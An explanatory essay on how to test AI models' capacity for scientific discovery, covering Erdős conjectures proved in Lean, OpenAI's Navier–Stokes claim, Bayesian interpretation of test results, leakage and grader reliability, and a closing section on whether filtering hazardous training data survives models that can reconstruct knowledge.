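Mathematics offers cleaner tests, because a computer can check a proof. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, collects on a website. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult still open. A solution by a person would have merited a paper in a leading journal.

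A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every logical step. People had fixed the formal statement beforehand, so the model could not substitute an easier one. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no web access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. One solution concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Suppose that removing a few lines from any finite part of a graph allows that part's points to be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of lines that may be removed grew with the size of the part.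 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

In further attempts, many of them with larger budgets, Astra solved three more conjectures. One of these dates from 1931 and concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two, $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$, have this property. Erdős conjectured that the largest number $N$ in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra showed that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there are sets with

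$$N \leq \varepsilon\,2^n.$$

Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, and 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures produced nothing. Astra solved the graph problem in all six of its attempts, but it solved two other conjectures in only one of three attempts each.

These figures are valuable because developers usually announce their successes without their failures. IO+, for instance, reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine of Erdős's problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the systems attempted 353 formal statements and settled nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were also obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for a few famous ones, such as the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI announced in May 2026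 that a model had disproved it.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made a larger claim on 8 September 2026, about the equations that describe the flow of water and air. For a fluid with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$, the Navier–Stokes equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\nabla^2u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $f$ is an outside force and the density is set to 1. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize of a million dollars for the answer.

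*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that a smooth outside force can make the flow break down. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains that this result corresponds to two of the alternatives in the institute's official problem statement. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Most people understand the problem as the case with no outside force, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out criteria for searching for breakdown in that case.

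The agents had earlier work to build on. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, extending an existing research programme to smooth forces. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from his prompts to Codex. If OpenAI did hear of their progress, just knowing that the approach was working would have helped it decide where to search.

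OpenAI has published a version of the proof in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a successful check in Lean doesn't guarantee that the proof in ordinary language is correct. A formal definition may differ slightly from the one mathematicians intended, in which case Lean would correctly verify a proof of a different statement. In September, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* described the result as neither confirmed nor refuted, because the early papers about it assumed the theorem was true. Chandra and colleagues list the problem among those that agents have solved, but they did not check the proof.

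On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many include Lean proofs and that OpenAI warns the others may contain errors, so 722 is not a count of confirmed discoveries. One manuscript concerns a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, which is a much weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Science 2.0 mentions a claim that AI has proved the hypothesis itself but does not endorse it, and without a verified proof the claim is not evidence of what models can do.

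### How much this says about discovery from little knowledge

People chose the question in every case, and most of the framework already existed. The results differ much more in how well anyone has checked them and in what is known about failures.

| Result | Source of the question | Check on the answer | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished physics problems | Specialists | Specialists' own numerical answers | 1 of 50 |
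| Whole physics projects | Physicists who had completed them | Numerical tests and a model grader | 122 of 168 for the best agent |
| Gluon formula | Physicists | Proof by a model, then checks by hand | Unknown |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | Agreement with known results | Unknown |
| Erdős conjectures | Erdős and others, selected by Bloom | Lean, with statements fixed beforehand | 66 of 68 within the budget |
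| Navier–Stokes | Clay Mathematics Institute | Lean proof from OpenAI | Unknown |

These successes are most relevant to the deductive parts of general relativity. A model that can adapt a five-dimensional black hole calculation to four dimensions could very probably calculate Mercury's orbit from the field equations, even if nobody had done so before. This supports Zahavy's concession that a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions.

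These results are weaker evidence about whether models could find those assumptions. An Erdős conjecture is a precise statement that is almost certainly either provable or disprovable, and Lean can reject any number of bad proofs. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. A search of that size is useful only if something can sort the good results from the bad. In 1911 a program could have tested a theory of gravity for conservation of energy and agreement with Newton, but Nordström's mistaken theory would have passed too.

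John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. But The News International reports that he sees the start of interesting physics as a "very artistic" process, in which someone meets a confusing fact and builds a model to explain it. The low pass rates on *FrontierPhysics* fit this view. The agents tested on it could draw on modern physics, yet they often failed when they had to decide what mattered. A model trained on historical text would face a more open task with much less knowledge.

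The graph problem gives some reason for optimism, because Astra disproved what Erdős and his colleagues had suspected, even though models may tend to favour the consensus in their training text. However, the test made this easier by explicitly allowing a disproof, whereas no one told Einstein that spacetime might not be flat.

None of these tests measures how much the models depended on their vast knowledge. Astra solved only three fewer problems without web search, but it had still been trained on the physics literature. To measure this dependence, developers would have to remove the relevant papers from the training data and train the model again, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia. That would be extremely expensive for a model of Astra's size, but the first comparison could use a much smaller model and a single branch of physics.

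## What a pass or a failure would show

Suppose that developers did remove general relativity from a training set, and that the resulting model then wrote down the field equations. How convincing this would be depends on how often a model without any talent for discovery would pass the same test. If $A$ means that the model can make discoveries of this kind, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(A \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}.$$

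These numbers are invented for illustration. Before the test, someone gives a model a 20% chance of having the ability and expects a capable model to pass half the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable, and 100 of those would pass. If 10% of the incapable models also passed because of leakage and hints, that would be another 80. A pass would then raise the probability of ability from 20% to 100/180, or about 56%. If only 1% of the incapable models passed, it would raise the probability to 100/108, or about 93%.

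A failure changes the probability much less than a pass does. On the leakier test, 100 capable models and 720 incapable ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is capable from 20% to about 12%. On the cleaner test, it falls to about 11%. Stopping leaks therefore makes a pass far more convincing but hardly changes what a failure means. To make a failure more convincing, testers need a test that capable models rarely fail. If capable models passed 90% of the time, a failure on the leakier test would lower the probability to under 3%. The Greek news site NewsNowGR describes a model that can't pass as merely a clever tool for search and statistics, but one failure couldn't establish that.

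Nobody knows the rate of false passes, so testers would have to measure it by running the test on models that almost certainly lack the ability. If none of 30 such runs passes, the true rate could still be about 10%. Testers would need about 300 runs without a pass to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. The choice of model also matters, because a weak model may fail to use leaked material that a strong one would remember.

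### Passing without the ability

Leakage is the most obvious cause of a false pass, and it has already occurred in models trained on old text. Dating every document correctly would not remove all of it. In a Hacker News discussion under a comment by eqmvii, the user gwern suggests that old papers that anticipated relativity may also have been more likely to survive and be scanned, since people later had more reason to keep them. A modern digital library may hold five editions of Riemann's lecture but no copy of a forgotten theory of the ether. To reduce this bias, testers could choose texts from a guide to the literature from the period, such as *Die Fortschritte der Physik*, which summarised each year's physics papers before anyone knew which would matter.

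A more drastic remedy is to remove human writing. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposes seven rediscovery tests in which an agent receives only data or a program to experiment with. In one, it has to find Maxwell's equations using a simulator of electric and magnetic fields. This prevents leakage through documents, but the agent would no longer be a language model that had read the physics of its day. Whoever wrote the simulator also chose which quantities it contains.

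Leading prompts are easier to control. In the January 2025 preprint of their proposal, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that historians of science supply the questions that the discoverers were asking before they knew what they would find. The prompt should not imply that an answer exists, so that the system can conclude that there is none. Any request still narrows the search, however. One solution is to give hints in stages and report the fewest with which the model succeeds.

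| What the testers provide | What a pass would show |
|---|---|
| The library and a request to solve an important problem | The model chose the problem and found the theory |
| A request for a better theory of gravity | It found the theory once someone had chosen the problem |
| A remark that the equality of the two kinds of mass needs explaining | It developed a clue that someone else had picked out |
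| The equivalence principle and the idea of a varying metric | It found the field equations |
| All the requirements Einstein had settled on by 1913 | It could do the deduction, as Zahavy already expects |

Each level needs a new session, since a model can still use any earlier hint that remains in the prompt. Zhang also divided his test of invented physics into stages, arguing that a single pass or fail doesn't show which skill is missing. But each of his stages starts from the model's previous answer, so a wrong rule can cause errors in every later stage, whereas each level of graded hints starts from a correct statement.

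Graders can also be too generous, and they disagree more than one might expect. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had people and language models judge what later astronomy papers had done with 90 research questions. He measured agreement with

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two careful people reached only $\kappa = 0.17$. If chance alone produced 40% agreement, that would mean they agreed about half the time. The leading language models agreed with one another much better, at 0.60. But when Mao compared each model with the professional annotator, agreement was only between 0.17 and 0.26, at best somewhat higher than between the two people. Agreement between models can therefore make a grading scheme look about three times as reliable as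 it is.

Zhang had a person settle large disagreements between his two model graders, but this misses cases in which both make the same mistake. He also found that a grader could be reliable for one invented world and unreliable for another. Graders of the relativity test can rely less on judgement by asking for numbers. A model that gives 1.75 arcseconds for the bending of starlight, and can show where the figure comes from, has gone beyond the equivalence principle, however it describes its theory. Graders could also read the model's answer mixed in with Nordström's theory and other proposals from the period, all rewritten in one style.

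Picking the best of many answers can make a pass weaker evidence of ability. Suppose an incapable model passes on 1% of attempts, a capable one on 50%, and the attempts are independent. If the developers make ten attempts and announce that at least one passed, an incapable model's chance of passing rises to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or almost 10%. The probability that the model has the ability is then about 72%, compared with 93% after a pass on a single attempt. Extra attempts don't cause this problem if the testers fix the number beforehand, publish every attempt and make the model choose its final answer. Failing all ten is also stronger evidence of inability than failing once, because a capable model would rarely fail ten times in a row.

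Hindsight in the choice of problem is harder to remove. A committee that wants to test for great discoveries will choose cases where the accepted theory was wrong. A model that proposed new laws of physics for every anomaly would do well on such a test but do physics badly. Astronomers explained Mercury's motion by a hidden planet, Vulcan, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts. Zahavy's argument implies that an AI trained to reduce its errors would have done the same. But the same reasoning had succeeded in 1846, when Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict where astronomers would find Neptune.

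The test should therefore include problems in which the conservative answer was right. A model with an 1845 cutoff could receive the data on Uranus, and one with a 1929 cutoff could receive the puzzle of beta decay, in which energy seemed to disappear from radioactive atoms. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy, but Wolfgang Pauli correctly proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino.

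Testers should also ask the model to compare theories that were plausible at the time. For special relativity, the obvious rival is Lorentz's proposal that the ether exists and objects shorten as they move through it. Djajadikerta notes that many physicists preferred this kind of explanation, including Michelson, whose own experiment had failed to detect the ether. For general relativity, the rivals would include Vulcan and Nordström's theory. A good answer would name a measurement that could decide between the rival theories. But choosing the right theory from a list would show less than inventing it. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease.

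### Failing despite the ability

A model may fail because it is too small or has read too little, and the historical-text models built so far have both problems. Benrimoh and colleagues do not treat a failure as final, because AI systems generally need large amounts of good data and the world of 1905 had produced far less of it. They also give the opposing argument that people have always developed intelligence from modest amounts of reading, so a system with the right design should not need today's internet. They conclude that at least some of the systems that will become superintelligent should pass.

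A model trained only on text from before general relativity might fail to derive the theory because the model is too small. One can check for this with a modern twin, like talkie's, whose training text includes general relativity. If the twin can't explain the theory or use it to calculate Mercury's orbit, the model trained on earlier text could not have derived it, and its failure would not be evidence about whether models can make discoveries. If the twin does both easily, size is a less likely explanation for the failure.

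A model could also fail because it cannot do experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes his robot Adam, which he calls the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Adam chose experiments on yeast genes that would distinguish between its competing hypotheses, ran the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A model that only reads depends on someone having already done the right experiment.

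Access to one experiment could make a great difference in the general relativity test. Astronomers before the First World War already had the equipment to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, and expeditions tried in 1912 and 1914, but bad weather and the outbreak of war prevented them from taking the measurement. Benrimoh and colleagues' rules would therefore let a model have this measurement if it asked. The result would exclude both Nordström's theory and the Entwurf theory, so giving the model the number unasked would be a large hint, and the testers would have to wait for the request. Benrimoh and colleagues would also accept systems with real or simulated senses, which would partly answer Zahavy's objection that discovery needs bodily experience.

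A failure may also mean that the test was too short. Einstein needed eight years, and he would have failed a test that ended in 1914. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest scaling the limits on time and computing to the discovery, and they think a system that needs far more resources than its human predecessors still has room for improvement. Testers could also publish results at several time and computing limits. These results would distinguish a model that reached the equivalence principle after a day and a varying metric after a week, but didn't finish in a month, from one that spent the month repeating Newton.

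Benrimoh and colleagues propose adding a score for closeness to pass and fail, such as how accurately the system predicts an orbit, but warn that closeness is hard to measure. For example, Asaph Hall accounted exactly for the anomaly in Mercury's motion by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, which had nothing to do with relativity. The Entwurf theory was three-quarters of the way to general relativity but accounted for less than half of the anomaly. A test that required several correct predictions, including the bending of light, would be harder to pass by accident.

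Finally, a grader may reject a correct answer because it looks unfamiliar. A model might present general relativity as a field on flat spacetime, and a grader looking for curvature could miss that the two are equivalent. Ansari and colleagues found that a grading program had rejected a correct answer merely because it was written in a different form. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* raises the more extreme possibility that an AI could develop mathematics that people cannot follow, and suggests that they might still recognise a discovery by how much it simplifies the predictions.

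### General intelligence or superintelligence

Even if a system clearly passed, people would still disagree about what to call the result. The Asia Business Daily quoted Hassabis as saying that if a system could do this, "that would be AGI". NewsNowGR reports that Elon Musk disagreed, arguing that Einstein was an absolute exception among humans, so the test in effect defines superintelligence, not general intelligence.

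The disagreement is partly about which people AGI should be compared with. By Hassabis's definition, AGI must have every cognitive capability that people have, including Einstein's. In Musk's reported objection, the standard for general intelligence is what people can usually do. By that standard, the test is much too hard, because almost everyone who has ever lived would fail it.

Benrimoh and colleagues were closer to Musk's position in January 2025, a year before Hassabis proposed his version. In their preprint, they called their proposal a test of "SI candidacy" (SI stands for superintelligence). They considered a pass a strong indication that a system could become superintelligent, but not proof that it already was, since a system that matches the best human thinkers has not yet exceeded them. In the version published in 2026, they wrote about transformative science instead.

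A better argument for Musk's label is that software can run faster than a brain and its owners can copy it. A system that worked like Einstein but a thousand times faster would get through his eight years of work on gravity in about three days. 4 gravitons' *einstein years* (2022) discusses a similar suggestion by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought that an Einstein sped up a thousandfold could safely be called superintelligent in theoretical physics. The post questions this using the only evidence available, the 76 years that Einstein lived. He made his greatest discoveries before he was 40 and spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory that did not work. A thousand more years of the same might have produced less than expected, though a thousand copies with different interests might do better.

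A single pass would not justify either label. Hassabis complains that current systems are inconsistent across subjects and sometimes fail at simple mathematics, and a system could discover general relativity and still have this fault. His conclusion would also need support from many other tests, most of them much more ordinary. Benrimoh and colleagues think one rediscovery would be remarkable and five or ten extraordinary, but even ten rediscovered theories in physics would be little evidence that a system could run a school. A clean pass would refute the narrower claim that such a system cannot produce new principles.

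### Old discoveries and open questions

Tests on unsolved problems avoid the worst difficulty of historical tests, because an answer that isn't known yet can't have leaked to the model. Benrimoh and colleagues include such a test as a later phase. Systems that had rediscovered something old would receive all current knowledge and work on urgent open problems, starting with mathematics and physics, where others can verify a solution. Wolf's proposal falls between historical tests and tests on unsolved problems, because it uses a discovery made after the model's cutoff.

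The drawback is that grading a new theory is slow and uncertain. Science 2.0 points out that a new theory of gravity that agrees with all existing data must still be tested against data nobody has collected. Einstein completed his equations on 25 November 1915, and British astronomers announced the eclipse results that confirmed his theory on 6 November 1919. A judge who allowed four years would have seen that confirmation with less than three weeks to spare, but would have missed the detection of gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first measured in 2015.

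Mao tested a compromise. A system proposes research questions using only papers from before a cutoff, the testers freeze the questions, and later papers show whether other scientists answered them, worked on them or ignored them. In one trial, with a cutoff at the end of 2020, the system questioned a published claim that the atmosphere of a distant planet, HD 209458b, contains little water. Three later analyses refuted the claim.

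The results depended heavily on the standard of success. Astronomers had worked on 96% of the questions that a language model wrote when prompted directly, but they had also worked on 73% of the questions filled in at random from templates. On the stricter measure of whether later papers had answered the question, the prompted model did no better than the random templates. The model had been trained on many of those later papers, yet its rate stayed about the same for a period after its training ended. Mao interprets this to mean that the model's memory helped it sound relevant without giving it any specific foresight. Later papers answered 39% of the questions from methods that first looked for gaps and conflicts in the earlier evidence, compared with 15% of those from direct prompting.

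These percentages depend on the graders, who Mao reports agreed poorly, although the comparisons between methods held up under three different judges. Attention from other scientists is also an imperfect measure of how good a question is. Einstein's equivalence principle of 1907 would have scored badly in 1911, because hardly anyone else had pursued it by then. To remove the effect of memory completely, Mao froze 200 new questions on 17 August 2026 and will score them against papers from 2027 to 2030.

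King prefers an even more distant test, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems that can automate Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050. He thinks progress is ahead of schedule. A system that reached this goal would settle the matter, but the challenge offers little guidance until then.

A failure on open problems is especially hard to interpret, because there may be nothing to find. Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that the age of simple, testable revolutions in physics is over. They suggest running both kinds of test together. If a system finds the laws of invented worlds and rediscovers old theories from old texts, but produces nothing comparable about the real world today, the obstacle may be physics rather than the system, since the remaining theories might be too complicated or impossible to test with any apparatus people can build. Without the historical results,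 this would look the same as a lack of ability.

### What learning an obscure algorithm would show

A model that learned an obscure algorithm from one training exposure would have shown that it could retain a rare passage among trillions of tokens and recall it when asked. Such memory would make the model more useful to anyone who works with little-known methods, but it would not be evidence that the model could have invented the algorithm.

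The algorithm test would give much stronger evidence about what it measures than the relativity test would. Researchers could compare models trained with and without the document to tell whether a model recalled the algorithm or worked it out. They could also invent 300 algorithms instead of using one famous theory, so that luck and a single leak into the training data would matter little. A failure would also be easier to diagnose. If the model can recognise the algorithm's steps but not produce them from the name, it has stored the method but cannot retrieve it.

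If the model also produces the algorithm without the document, the result is more relevant to relativity, because the model has worked something out from other knowledge, though on a small scale. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* includes two tests of this kind. The agent must find a fast way of sorting from examples of sorted lists, or discover Huffman coding, which shortens a text by giving its most common characters the shortest codes. A computer can immediately check whether these methods work and how well, but no computer could have done that for a theory of gravity in 1911. Success at such problems would therefore be only weak evidence that a model could derive relativity.

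### Filtering hazardous training data

Some developers remove documents about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, from the training data, hoping to keep the model from helping anyone misuse that knowledge. If a model can work out the missing material from the rest of science, removing the documents does less to prevent misuse.

Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data answers 80% of a set of hazardous questions, and one trained on filtered data answers 10%. Filtering has lowered the score by 70 percentage points. If a later model, trained with the same documents removed, can reconstruct enough to answer 60%, the benefit of filtering falls to 20 points.

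Filtering has worked well in experiments so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models stayed ignorant of the subject even when the researchers tried hard to teach it to them afterwards, and they did not get worse at other tasks. In 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. If larger models could easily work out the missing knowledge, one would expect filtering to become less effective.

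However, both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which can reason for hours, run programs and search for information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that a filtered model could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. Filtering therefore can't stop a model from using material it looks up, and a model that derives the material step by step puts it into its own context in much the same way.

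How much protection still comes from removing information from training data probably depends on the kind of information. A model can't reason from general principles to a detail that people found only by trial and error in a laboratory. But a capable model could work out a conclusion that follows from textbook science. To prevent that, developers might have to remove the textbooks too, which would make the model less useful to doctors and biologists.

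Before relying on a training-data filter, developers could withhold a harmless subject about as difficult as the filtered one, give the model time, tools and graded hints, and record how much of the subject it rebuilds. Asking only quick questions would measure what the model remembers and could miss what it can work out. Developers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because a filter that was adequate for one may not be adequate for the next.
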